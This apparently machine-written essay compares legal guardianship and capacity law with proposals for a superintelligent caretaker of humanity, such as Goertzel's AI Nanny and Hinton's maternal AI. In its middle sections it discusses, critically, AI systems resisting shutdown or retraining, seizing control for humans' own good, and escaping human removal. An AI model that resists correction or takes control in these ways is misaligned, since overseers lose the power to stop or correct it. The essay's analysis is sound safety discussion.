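# Guardianship as a model for protecting humans in the care of a superintelligence

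## What guardianship is and why it is considered for humanity

Guardianship is a legal arrangement in which a court gives one person, the guardian, the power to make decisions for another, the ward, who cannot protect themselves. The ward's status is called wardship. Wards may be children with no parent able to look after them, or adults with dementia, brain injuries or severe intellectual disabilities. A guardian can often choose where the ward lives and which medical treatment the ward receives, and must use that power for the ward's benefit. The court supervises the guardian and can dismiss them.

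Governments have applied the same idea to whole peoples, and it can be stretched to humanity as a whole. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. If one gained decisive power over humans and used it for what it took to be their good, it would be a superintelligent guardian, and humanity would be something like its ward. How useful this comparison is depends on how guardianship works, and above all on what makes guardians treat their wards well.

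### One guardianship from start to finish

In an invented case in Washington State, Ruth is 58, lives alone and has had a stroke. She forgets her medicines and has twice left a pan burning on the stove. Her brother petitions a court to appoint a guardian for her. According to The Arc of Washington (2024), a disability organisation, he must show that Ruth is unable to meet essential requirements for her physical health, safety or self-care, that the appointment is necessary to prevent a significant risk of harm, and that no less restrictive alternative can meet her needs. Under the last condition, the petition fails if a visiting nurse and a locked pill dispenser would keep Ruth safe.

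The guardianship statute of the Washington State Legislature puts several people and steps between the petition and the order. Ruth receives notice of the hearing. A court visitor investigates her situation for the judge, an attorney can argue for what Ruth herself wants, and a professional evaluates her condition. She has rights at the hearing, where the judge must decide whether she has capacity, the legally recognised ability to make a given decision for herself. The answer can be yes for some decisions and no for others, and The Arc of Washington notes that courts can appoint a limited guardian for someone who manages well in part of life. In Ruth's case the judge gives her brother power over medical treatment and housing and leaves the rest of her life to her. For her savings the judge appoints a conservator, Washington's name for the person who manages a ward's property. (Some other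 states use "conservatorship" for any guardianship of an adult.)

From that day the brother is a fiduciary, someone legally bound to act loyally for another person and to account for his actions. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Duties of guardian for adult*, he owes Ruth "the highest duty of good faith and care". Loyalty requires him to choose for her sake, so he may not pick the cheapest nursing home to leave more for himself to inherit. Care requires him to find out what an operation involves before he consents to it. The ban on self-dealing prevents him from acting on both sides of a transaction, for instance by paying his own company to look after her. He must also report what he has done, with figures where money is involved. Washington Courts say that conservators, too, have duties of prudence and loyalty.

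Besides honesty, the statute requires a guardian to promote the ward's self-determination as far as is reasonably feasible, and forbids him to substitute his own moral or religious values for hers. If Ruth has refused blood transfusions all her life on religious grounds, her brother's view that this is foolish should carry no weight.

Suppose the judge orders a yearly report in which the brother describes Ruth's health, the decisions he made for her and whether she still needs a guardian. The brother never decides the extent of his own powers. The judge can question him, narrow those powers or replace him. After two years of therapy, Ruth manages her medicines with reminders on her phone. This less restrictive alternative now meets her needs, so there are no longer grounds for the guardianship, and the judge ends it and discharges the brother.

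### Where the power comes from

In common-law countries, a court's authority to take decisions away from an adult who has broken no law comes from *parens patriae* (Latin for "parent of the country"), the doctrine that the state may act as guardian of those who cannot protect themselves. The Supreme Court of Canada reviewed the doctrine's history in *E. (Mrs.) v. Eve* (1986), a case about whether a court could authorise the sterilisation of a woman with an intellectual disability.

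The English Crown was already looking after people of unsound mind when *De Prerogativa Regis*, an instrument of the thirteenth or early fourteenth century, recognised and restricted its power to do so. No surviving document from before then explains why the Crown had this role. One guess is that Edward I took it from feudal lords, who had an interest in seizing the land of a tenant too ill to perform his duties. Wardship of children began separately as a property right, and its original purpose was to protect the guardian's rights rather than the child's.

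The Court of Wards and Liveries heard both kinds of case until 1660. The Court of Chancery, over which the Lord Chancellor presided, continued the wardship of children after that, although in theory it should have ended when the Court of Wards and the feudal tenures were abolished. *English Child Custody Law, 1660-1839* (Abramowicz, 1999) explains that a 1660 statute had allowed fathers to name guardians for their children in their wills, and someone had to settle the family disputes that followed.

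In *Eyre v Shaftesbury* (1722), a mother disputed the appointment of her son's guardian and asked Chancery to stop him from taking the boy out of her home if the appointment stood. The court upheld the appointment and let the guardian have the boy during the day and manage his education, but required him to return the boy to his mother every night. The court reasoned that because guardianship was "a matter of trust", the court had a "superintendency" over the guardian.

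The mother's side had invoked *parens patriae* in argument, but the court did not take up the phrase until it reheard the dispute in 1725, and its authorities were weak. One was a passing remark in a 1696 case, for which the judge had cited nothing. Another was *Beverley's Case* of 1603, which concerned the Crown's care of "idiots and lunatics". A 1658 reprint had changed "idiot" to "infant", so the Crown's care of children rests in part on a misprint. Abramowicz argues that the justification for supervision was that a guardian is a trustee and therefore answers to a judge, while *parens patriae* explained why Chancery, rather than another court, should hear these cases.

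I think this is the sounder half of the inheritance, and William Blackstone put it at the centre of his account of English law about forty years later. He described the Lord Chancellor as the supreme guardian of all infants, "idiots" and "lunatics", and said the Chancellor would check and punish a guardian who abused his trust, and sometimes remove him.

Chancery went on to treat fathers in the same way. In *Wellesley v Beaufort* (1827), a father of notorious habits tried to recover his children from his dead wife's relatives. Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, based the jurisdiction on necessity, because the law has to give someone the care of people who cannot care for themselves. He added that Chancery had acted only for children who owned property because it had no means of acting otherwise. The next year, the House of Lords upheld the court's power to remove a father. Lord Manners thought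 the limits of the jurisdiction were impossible to state, and the Supreme Court of Canada agreed in 1986 that nobody can define its scope, although courts must use it in line with its protective purpose. According to ICLR's legal glossary entry *Parens patriae*, the power over adults in England now belongs to the Court of Protection, and the power over children belongs to the Family Division and the Family Court.

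In the United States the power went to the individual states. The federal government has no inherent prerogatives of this sort, as the federal circuit court for the Southern District of New York held in *In re Barry* in 1844. The leading early case is *Ex parte Crouse*, which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided in January 1839. As Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *American Constitutionalism*, Mary Ann Crouse's mother told a justice of the peace that she could not control her daughter's "vicious conduct", and he committed the girl to the Philadelphia House of Refuge. Her father sought her release, arguing that she had never had a jury trial.

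The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled against him. It held that the House of Refuge was a school and not a prison, and that the "common guardian of the community" could take the place of incompetent or corrupt parents. The judges knew of no natural right to be free of restraints that serve a child's welfare, and they thought releasing Mary Ann would be an act of extreme cruelty.

In *Eyre*, a private guardian held the power, supervised by a court that was ready to send the boy home at night. The important change by the time of *Crouse* was that the state itself was the guardian, and the court answered a complaint about confinement by pointing to the state's good intentions.

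### Where the doctrine gives out

American juvenile courts developed from the reasoning of *Crouse*, which the U.S. Supreme Court rejected in *In re Gault* in 1967. An Arizona judge had found 15-year-old Gerald Gault delinquent for an indecent telephone call and sent him to a state institution. An adult convicted of the same offence faced a fine of $5 to $50 or at most two months in jail. When a lawyer later asked which section of the law Gerald had broken, the judge could not give the number of the section on lewd language. Arizona allowed no appeal in juvenile cases, and Gerald's lawyers complained that he had also been denied notice of the charges, counsel and the chance to cross-examine his accuser.

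Defenders of the system answered such complaints by saying that a child has a right "not to liberty but to custody", so a state that locks up a child for his own good takes nothing from him and only supplies the custody he was owed. The U.S. Supreme Court did not accept this. It called the meaning of *parens patriae* "murky" and its historic credentials "of dubious relevance", since the phrase came from Chancery's protection of children and their property and had left no trace in the history of criminal law. The Court objected only to extending the doctrine to juvenile courts and left Chancery's own jurisdiction intact. But the case has a wider practical lesson, which is that skill and goodwill did not make up for the missing procedure. The Court granted that the founders of the juvenile courts had the highest motives, yet found that their "unbridled discretion" had often produced arbitrary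 results. It also quoted a national commission's finding that in many cities the system's staff were better educated and better equipped than their counterparts in the adult courts.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989) concerns a state that did too little, rather than too much as in *Gault*. The county first heard in January 1982 that Joshua DeShaney's father was beating him. A year later, a hospital treated the boy for bruises, and the county obtained temporary custody but returned him to his father for lack of evidence. A caseworker then visited the home every month, recorded injuries to his head, and did nothing more. In March 1984, the father beat Joshua, then four, into a coma, leaving him with severe, permanent brain damage.

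Joshua and his mother sued. They argued that the county had known of the danger and had undertaken to protect him, and so had a constitutional duty to do it competently. The Court disagreed, by six votes to three. It held that the Due Process Clause limits what the state may do to people but does not oblige it to protect them from each other. A duty to protect does arise when the state confines someone, as in a prison or a mental hospital, because confinement takes away that person's ability to look after themselves. Knowing about a danger or expressing an intention to help does not create the duty. The Court left open whether Joshua had a claim under Wisconsin's negligence law, and whether a child placed in a foster home by the state is in a situation similar enough to a prisoner's for the constitutional duty to apply.

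Justice Brennan, in dissent, started from what Wisconsin had done, which was to set up a system that channelled every report of abuse to one department. Neighbours, police and hospital staff had all passed on what they knew, and it was then up to the department to decide whether to act. He argued that a state that cuts off other sources of help and then withholds its own cannot disclaim responsibility for the result.

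I think Brennan's account of dependence is better, because people can lose the ability to get help without anyone locking them up. But the majority's rule is the law, and it exposes a gap in the doctrine. Ruth's brother owed her duties because a court had appointed him and a statute defined those duties. *Parens patriae* alone is a power to protect, and its holder can know that a child is in danger without having a constitutional duty to help.

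### Why the question arises for humanity

Most proposals for living safely alongside advanced AI try to keep humans from ending up in its care. One of the most developed is in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as smart as humans and able to carry out complex plans over long periods, a lower bar than superintelligence. Today such a system would be the property of the company that built it. If its goals differed from the company's, the company would want to switch it off or retrain it, and the system would have reason to resist. The two sides would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best to disable the other first, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

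Their solution is to give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs done to them. Humans could then trade with AIs, for example by offering computing power in return for a cure for a disease. Both sides gain from each exchange, and the prospect of many more is worth more to each side than defeating the other now. Promising not to switch AIs off helps much less in their model, because humans cannot credibly commit to keeping that promise as AIs grow more capable. A treaty in which each side promises not to destroy the other also fails, because no court could enforce it and the victims of a breach would not survive to sue.

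All of this assumes that humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they may have for longer than many people expect, because trade depends on comparative advantage, meaning who gives up least by doing a task. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI can produce either 100 research results or 20 repairs to its equipment with an hour of computing time, and that a person can produce 1 result or 2 repairs in an hour. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five results for each repair, while the person gives up only half a result. Both therefore gain if the person does the repairs in exchange for anything between half a result and five results each.

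The arithmetic does not show that the person can live on the proceeds. People need land, food and energy. If the same land and energy could run a new machine that does more repairs than the person, the AI gains more by taking the land than by hiring its occupant. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that these rights are "not a panacea". Under their model, humans have no guarantee once trade with them stops being profitable, and a peace based on mutual profit then needs some other support.

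Humans could also lose their influence peacefully. Some people who favour legal freedoms for AIs describe a future in which the human share of wealth, prestige and decision-making shrinks to very little, while humans keep their legal rights. They compare this to the decline of the landed aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. The aristocracy lost its dominance, but many of its members still lived very well because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

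The comparison with a declining lord is too reassuring. He kept his estate because courts and police still protected it, and the people who staffed them were humans who needed property law as much as he did. Humans with almost no influence over the institutions around them would keep their rights only as long as the more powerful party chose to honour them.

In either case, people would depend on a party they could neither bargain with nor coerce. Guardianship is worth considering because the law has long experience with people in that position. Humans would take Ruth's place, and the superintelligence would take her brother's. Whatever in the AI's design or character led it to act for human benefit would take the place of his fiduciary duty. The analogy is already imperfect, because Ruth had lost abilities, while humans would be as able as they are now but far less capable than the superintelligence.

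A more serious mismatch concerns who can remove the guardian. Ruth was reasonably safe because a court could summon her brother, read his reports and dismiss him, and because the state behind that court was stronger than he was. Ordinary guardianship depends on a power above the guardian that can remove him. A superintelligent guardian would by definition hold decisive power over humans, so no human court could remove it against its will. It would resemble the Crown in Lord Eldon's account more than Ruth's brother, a guardian of last resort with undefined powers and no Chancellor over it. It could be removed only if humans had set up a body able to overrule it before it gained that power, and if that body could still overrule it afterwards.

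## Proposals for a superintelligent caretaker

Some researchers have proposed building a guardian for humanity, and others have described what life under one might be like. In Ruth's case, the law and the court settled what her brother could and could not do, who could stop him, and when his power would end. The designers of a machine guardian have to settle the same things before they switch it on, because they may not get a chance later. Most proposals are specific about what the machine would do for people but vague about who could stop it.

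### The AI Nanny

The most detailed design is the "AI Nanny", which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagined in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). The machine would be perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to safely reach the Singularity, the point at which machines improve themselves far beyond human understanding.

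Goertzel argues that nobody can stop technology from advancing, and that as it advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and skill. He asks readers to picture a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists teaming up with terrorists. He thinks governments are too slow to keep watch, and that a nanny would be much easier to build than a machine that people could trust to bring about a good Singularity. He does not want to halt new technology permanently, but he concludes that a temporary guardian is probably worth trying to build.

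The nanny would have access to surveillance systems all over the world, control a huge force of robots, and be connected to factories, buildings and self-driving cars. It would have orders to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods, and to prevent any technology that threatened its ability to achieve its other goals.

Goertzel gives the nanny a "strong inhibition" against changing its own goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It should stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misunderstood its goals. It must hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he calls somewhat arbitrary.

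Nobody in this design can stop the nanny. Suppose it plans to close every private laboratory that can synthesise DNA. To obey the rule about unpopular actions, it must itself forecast what people would think. If it predicts that 55 per cent would object, it could go ahead, because that may not count as a strong majority. The scientists who lose their laboratories would have nobody to appeal to. The rule would also not protect a small minority from a harm that most people were content with.

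People can suggest corrections to the nanny's goals, but here too the nanny decides whether they are right. Goertzel admits that the nanny might misread even the instruction to be open-minded, and he would want people to gain experience with such a system before giving it too much power. This precaution is sensible, but it applies only before the guardianship begins.

Goertzel chose the word "nanny" because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. But his AI nanny would hand the world to a more intelligent AI, so humanity could change guardians without ever becoming independent. He hopes that two centuries of protected research would help people decide what kind of Singularity they want, and says he has no idea what would happen after that. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, also considered a nanny designed to prevent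 the Singularity forever, whose guardianship would have no end date.

Goertzel expects the nanny to keep the goals it starts with. He argues that the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no reason to swap them for selfish ones. Critics cited Steve Omohundro's argument that AIs will tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that this applies to AIs competing with others of similar strength, and the nanny would have no such rivals.

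The reply leaves out a more ordinary reason for seeking power, which is that power helps the nanny do its job. A nanny ordered to protect people for 200 years cannot do so if they switch it off in year three, so it has a reason to stop them even if it has no rivals and no ambition.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a nanny AI safe requires solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI, meaning a superintelligence that keeps human-friendly goals even as it rewrites itself. If they are right, building a nanny first would gain very little time, because anyone able to build it safely would already be close to building the Friendly AI it was supposed to wait for.

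Goertzel has part of an answer to Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection. Since the nanny must not change itself much, its builders can skip the problem of preserving its goals through repeated self-improvement. But they would still have to define what counts as protecting people, or as an action that a strong majority would oppose, well enough for a machine that runs the world. Goertzel thought this manageable for a system with explicitly written goals, and harder for one whose designers only weakly understood its workings. Developers now make the leading AIs by training large neural networks, which is much closer to his hard case and makes the objection more convincing than his optimism.

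Alexey Turchin agrees that the nanny would be hard to control, so he proposes a version without superintelligence. His "AI police" would be a worldwide surveillance system running on narrow AI, which can do particular tasks but has no general intelligence. It would identify people likely to commit terrorism or build an unauthorised AI, and stop them before they act. Turchin expects a nuclear superpower's intelligence service to first use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and then extend its control to anyone who might be dangerous. He presents this as a temporary measure and cites a more limited Chinese system against ordinary crime as a precedent.

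Turchin's proposal avoids an uncontrollable machine by making an intelligence service the guardian. Its officers could switch the system off, but the people under surveillance, including almost everyone outside the country that ran it, could not. The arrangement would end only if the officers voluntarily gave up an unmatched advantage.

### Hinton's mother and child

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told the Ai4 industry conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that AI needed something like maternal instincts. He reasoned that a baby's control over its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

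Geoffrey Hinton returned to the idea in October 2026 at Starmus, a science festival in the Canary Islands. In EFE's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), the AI he describes would be more like a mother programmed to care for a helpless baby than an obedient assistant. Fabbretti (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton, uno de los padres de la IA*, reports that he wants AI to care about people even more than about itself and thinks almost nobody is working on how to achieve this. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) quotes him telling *The Telegraph* that "we're toast" unless developers make AIs that "really care about us".

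Hinton relies on the machine's concern for people to guide it where its instructions are incomplete, and offers no list of permitted and forbidden actions like Goertzel's. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, Ma (2026) relates an example Hinton gave to *The Atlantic*, in which people tell an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could have a better world to live in.

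An AI could understand what people meant without caring about it. Hinton told *The Atlantic* that the main concern of present AIs is to achieve whatever goal they have, and that we may be safer with an AI whose main concern is human well-being. He said that even a very benevolent superintelligence, being so much smarter than us, would often take control "because that's the way to get stuff done", but would push people aside only when its mission required it.

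The baby's control over its mother therefore depends on her caring about it. If she stopped caring, its crying would achieve nothing. The baby also could not check whether she was right. At Starmus, Hinton compared humans facing a far superior AI to rats, which will never understand prime numbers. According to La Capital's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he said that if such an AI tells you something is true, you had better believe it. A judge can read Ruth's brother's report and ask whether the operation was necessary. Humans in Hinton's picture could also ask, but they might be unable to judge the answer.

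Courts do not rely on parental feeling alone even for human parents, and Chancery could take children away from an unfit father. Hinton also wants outside checks on AI. He told *The Atlantic* that governments should have independent evaluators to test models, and *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. Those checks could catch an uncaring AI before it gained power, but he has not explained how anyone would remove one that already had power.

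He also questioned whether developers could give an AI a protective disposition that would persist even if it could modify its own code, according to EconoTimes, which relied on EFE's reporting from Starmus. There is a reasonable argument that it would persist. An AI that cared about people would not deliberately delete its concern for them, just as a mother who loves her child would refuse a pill that made her stop loving him or her, because she can see what would happen to the child.

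But this covers only changes whose effects the AI foresees. It might accidentally weaken its concern for humans while rewriting part of itself to work faster, and would then have less reason to repair the damage. Goertzel proposed forbidding the nanny from changing itself rapidly. Hinton has no equivalent rule, and he also sets no date for his caretaker to step down. Babies grow into adults whom their mothers cannot control, but nothing in his comparison suggests how humans would catch up with a superintelligence.

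Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, rejected the maternal framing at Ai4 in 2025 and asked for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, objects more broadly to training AI to take on human characteristics. He thinks this could make AI harder to control and could lead to technologies with their own goals that compete with people for resources, according to EFE's *Directivo de Microsoft alerta contra entrenar la IA* (2026). Suleyman's *¿Tiene Claude derechos?* (2026) describes present AI agents as designed to follow instructions, with no innate preferences or underlying motives.

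Hinton and Suleyman also disagree about whether present AI is conscious, but the maternal proposal does not depend on that. It needs an AI that reliably protects people, whatever it feels. Their disagreement about the proposal is over whether it is safer to give a powerful machine a motive of its own. Hinton argues that it is, because a machine without one will still invent subgoals to carry out its instructions, some of them dangerous to people. But Suleyman is right about the risk. An AI that loved humanity would have the same reason to ignore a shutdown order that a loving mother has to refuse a screaming toddler the car keys.

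### Whose morals the caretaker enforces

A caretaker that lasted would also have to decide how people should live. The physicist Max Tegmark described several possible outcomes in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), as scenarios to think about rather than as designs he recommends. Three of them are forms of guardianship. In the "benevolent dictator" scenario, everyone knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people are glad of it. They can choose between regions with very different ways of life, but they cannot choose to be without the AI. (The philosopher Robert Sparrow objects that such a master takes away people's freedom however kindly it treats them.)

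The "protector god" intervenes only in ways that leave people feeling in control of their own lives, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. To stay hidden, it has to let some avoidable suffering happen. People under the protector god would feel freer than people under the dictator, but they would be worse off in that they could not contest a guardianship they did not know about. Ruth, by contrast, received notice of her hearing and could argue against the appointment.

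In the "zookeeper" scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive, and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. The AI may provide food and safety, but for its own purposes. In all three scenarios, humans cannot dismiss the AI, and no date is set for it to leave. Whether they live under the dictator or the zookeeper depends entirely on the AI's goals, and they cannot change one into the other.

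The Cambridge philosophers Price and Vold suspect that even a well-meaning machine would lead to a kind of zoo for humans. They argue that a superintelligence that behaved no better than people would be extremely dangerous, because humans do terrible things to each other and to other animals. We could not trust even our own side's AI if we had taught it that some suffering does not matter. They conclude that, to be safe, we need machines that are morally better than we are.

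Price and Vold see two difficulties with this. The "getting started" problem is that people have to tell the machine what to aim for while they are confused about their own ideals and disagree with each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" would have the machine work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. The "destination" problem is that a morally better machine may discourage lapses that people now take for granted, such as favouring their own group. It might do this so skilfully that nobody notices the restrictions, leaving people in what Price and Vold call "a well-curated moral zoo".

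They find a small version of both problems in health care. An AI could allocate a hospital system's resources more fairly than people do if someone specified its goals correctly, but senior doctors would lose some discretion. They add that losing a freedom is not always bad, citing the freedoms to keep slaves, put children to work in factories and smoke in restaurants.

Their conclusion, that giving machines general intelligence also means giving them moral authority, goes too far. An AI can have excellent values and refuse to help with cruelty without policing everyone else. Even if Ruth's brother is a better person than she is, Washington's statute forbids him to substitute his moral values for hers.

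The examples of slavery, child labour and smoking in restaurants also involve harm to other people. Preventing such harm is the job of ordinary criminal and public health law and does not require a guardian. An AI that frees a slave protects the slave from someone else, whereas an AI that forces a blood transfusion on Ruth overrides her decision about her own body. A caretaker with decisive power might sometimes have to stop people from harming others in order to protect anyone at all, but safety gives it no reason to override a decision like Ruth's. However, people disagree about what counts as harming others, and any of Tegmark's three AIs would settle that disagreement itself.

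### Designs that refuse the role

Some AI companies instruct their models not to become guardians at all. Microsoft AI published a 37-page draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) on 14 September, and Microsoft intends it to guide its models from 2027. The code sets behavioural boundaries for Microsoft's own models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*), and Suleyman told Reuters that it is a constitution of sorts for future ones (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). According to Revell (2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), it aims to keep humans in "meaningful control" of the development of superintelligence.

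Microsoft ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. It may therefore do what people ask within those rules, but only until they choose to end its authority. A guardian would consider whether stopping was good for the ward, whereas Microsoft's model must stop even if the order is foolish.

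Microsoft's rules avoid the worst feature of Goertzel's nanny, but they don't serve its purpose, which was to prevent other people from building dangerous technology. The rules bind only Microsoft's models, so they don't restrict what other developers build, whether that is a caretaker or something worse.

Anthropic published a constitution for its AI model, Claude, in January 2026. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to be "broadly safe", which means above all not undermining legitimate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it may not resist correction by lying, sabotage or escape. Anthropic gives broad safety priority even over Claude's wider ethical judgement, because training is imperfect and a model could have bad values without knowing it. The mother in Hinton's proposal has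 no such reason to defer, and acts if she is sure that she knows best.

Anthropic does not intend the restriction to be permanent and expects to give its models more autonomy as trust in them grows. It considers granting AI irrevocable high-stakes power a much more serious step, which people might take unwisely or by accident. For Ruth's brother, a judge decided when trust was sufficient, but under Anthropic's constitution, the company that trains and sells Claude decides how much autonomy to give it.

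## Who can be made a ward: capacity and the right to decide unwisely

Goertzel and Hinton both assume that humans would need a caretaker once machines were far cleverer than them. Before a court gives someone power over an adult, however, somebody must prove that the adult lacks the capacity to make the decision in question. Being less clever than the proposed guardian does not prove this. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets out the test for incapacity in detail.

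### The test in England

Suppose Ruth lived in England, and her doctors wanted to operate on a narrowed artery in her neck to make another stroke less likely. The law starts by assuming that she can decide for herself. Anyone who disagrees must prove it on the balance of probabilities, meaning that her incapacity has to be more likely than not. They must prove it for this decision at this time, so a finding made in the week after her stroke settles nothing about the following spring. (Different rules apply to young children.)

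Before anyone treats Ruth as unable to decide, they must take all practicable steps to help her. The surgeon could draw the artery for her, use short sentences, and come back in the morning when she is less tired. If she understands that explanation, it doesn't matter that she couldn't follow the hospital's leaflet.

Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a patient is unable to decide about an operation if she fails to meet any one of four requirements. She must be able to understand the relevant information, including the foreseeable consequences of having the operation, refusing it or putting off the choice. She must be able to retain that information long enough to decide, though she may forget it later the same day. She must be able to use or weigh it, here by comparing the risk of a stroke with the risk of surgery. She must also be able to communicate her decision, if only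 by squeezing someone's hand.

For her to lack capacity, section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* also requires that her inability to decide result from an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain. Courts ask whether she can decide before they ask why she can't. A judge who started with the diagnosis might assume that the stroke explained anything odd about her answer.

Nobody may treat Ruth as unable to decide merely because her decision is unwise. If she weighs the risks and refuses because her sister died on an operating table, the surgeon can argue with her but cannot operate. If she lacks capacity, the Court of Protection can decide in her best interests or appoint a deputy to do so. A deputy's role in English law corresponds to her brother's.

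### Refusing to live and refusing to believe

The protection for unwise decisions matters most when the decision is fatal. In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V* (2015), Mr Justice MacDonald had to decide whether a woman, C, could refuse dialysis. C had built her life around looks, money and what she called her "sparkly" lifestyle. Within a year she had breast cancer, a long relationship broke down, and she lost her business and home. She then took an overdose that damaged her liver and kidneys. One consultant thought her kidneys had an 85 to 95 per cent chance of recovering with continued treatment, although the odds were falling over time. Without dialysis she would probably die within ten days. C refused it, and her two elder daughters supported her.

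The hospital accepted that C could understand and retain the information and communicate her decision, but argued that she could not use or weigh the information. Two psychiatrists agreed. They thought she could not accept her good prognosis or imagine a future after recovery, probably because of a personality disorder. A third psychiatrist found that she had capacity, but did not explain his reasoning in his report.

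MacDonald decided in C's favour. The medical notes showed that her doctors had been less consistently hopeful than the two psychiatrists supposed. On 2 November one doctor told her that nobody could predict how long recovery would take or how complete it would be, and the next day a psychiatrist treated her pessimism as evidence that she lacked capacity. C had also said that she knew she could get better and did not want to. She was exhausted by treatment, feared a lifetime of dialysis, and did not want to grow old or poor. MacDonald held that someone who considers a fact and chooses to give it no weight has still weighed it. Since C had capacity, the court had no power to consider what was best for her. She had died by April 2016, when the same court ruled on whether to keep her family's identity secret.

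The distinction between being unable to weigh a fact and giving it no weight is right in principle but hard to apply to another person's mind. C sometimes denied that she would recover and sometimes acknowledged that she might, and MacDonald thought the evidence could reasonably be interpreted in several ways. The burden of proof was therefore very important, because if C had had to prove that she could decide, the same evidence might have led to forced dialysis. Her doctors said this would require sedating her almost to unconsciousness each time.

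Sudiksha Thirumalesh, a 19-year-old with a rare degenerative disease, wanted more treatment than her doctors thought worthwhile. In 2023 her hospital asked the Court of Protection to approve palliative care and the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment. She hoped to try an experimental therapy in North America and did not believe her doctors when they said she was close to death. The judge held that she lacked capacity because she could not use or weigh information she did not believe. Sudiksha died five weeks later.

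The Court of Appeal overturned that finding in July 2024. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, Lady Justice King held that disbelief may indicate that a patient cannot understand or weigh information, but does not prove it. The stricter rule came from a judge's misreading of a 1997 case. No one could identify a mental illness or loss of brain function in Sudiksha, and the two psychiatrists who assessed her had concluded that she had capacity.

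This ruling matters to anyone whose adviser knows far more than they do. Under it, an English patient can understand the best medical opinion available, disbelieve it and still have the right to decide. Sudiksha's right to decide cannot have depended on her being correct, because the medical evidence that she was dying was overwhelming. Hinton, by contrast, said that people had better believe what a vastly superior AI tells them.

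### Abolishing the test

C kept her right to decide because she passed the test. Many disability-rights advocates object to having a test at all. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities distinguished legal capacity, which everyone has because they are human, from mental capacity, a person's skill at making decisions, which varies. The Committee concluded that no deficit in decision-making skills, real or supposed, can justify taking away someone's right to decide.

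The Committee rejected tests of whether a person can use or weigh information. It argued that states apply these tests in ways that discriminate against disabled people, and that assessors wrongly presume they can judge accurately how another person thinks. C's case gives some support to both complaints. Plenty of people with no diagnosis stubbornly refuse good advice, and nobody takes them to court. And two experienced psychiatrists agreed on an interpretation of C's thinking, but the judge reached a different one.

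The Committee wants states to abolish guardianship and replace it with supported decision-making, in which others help someone decide but do not decide for them. Ruth might choose a friend to sit in on her consultations, or write down what she would want after another stroke. If nobody can work out what she wants even after significant efforts, those around her should act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences rather than on her best interests. A state that offers support but also keeps guardianship has not complied.

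Hard cases make a better objection to the Committee's absolutism than legal history does. *Best interests, benefit, will and preference*, which compares the law in the United Kingdom and Ireland, quotes Szmukler's objection that this absolutism is at odds with centuries of legal acceptance of involuntary treatment. That is true, but a long history doesn't justify a practice. The hard cases include patients who are in a coma, or who may seriously harm themselves or others, and people interviewed for *Involuntary mental health treatment in the era of the United Nations Convention* disagreed about them. One user of mental health services feared that any exception would become a "loophole", while a clinician said that "real life is not conducive to absolutes".

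Supporters of the Committee have a good answer for conditions that develop slowly. *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons* argues that they need not identify a point at which someone with dementia becomes incapable, because support can increase with the person's needs, from plainer explanations to a reconstruction of what the person would want. But if a patient is in a coma, whoever does the reconstructing decides whether the ventilator stays on. The Committee has changed the standard the decision-maker must follow without removing their power, and calling the arrangement "support" makes that power harder to see.

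The hardest cases involve people who can say clearly what they want. Suppose a man in a psychotic episode wants to live, but refuses food because he believes the nurses have poisoned it. The best-interpretation rule does not help, since it applies to people whose wishes nobody can discover. A friend could taste the food in front of him, and the English Act would also require the nurses to try something like this. If that fails, his supporters must either let him starve or put his wish to live above his refusal. Overriding his refusal requires them to judge how well his mind is working, which the Committee wanted to stop. The English test is better here because it makes this judgement explicit and requires whoever makes it to prove it.

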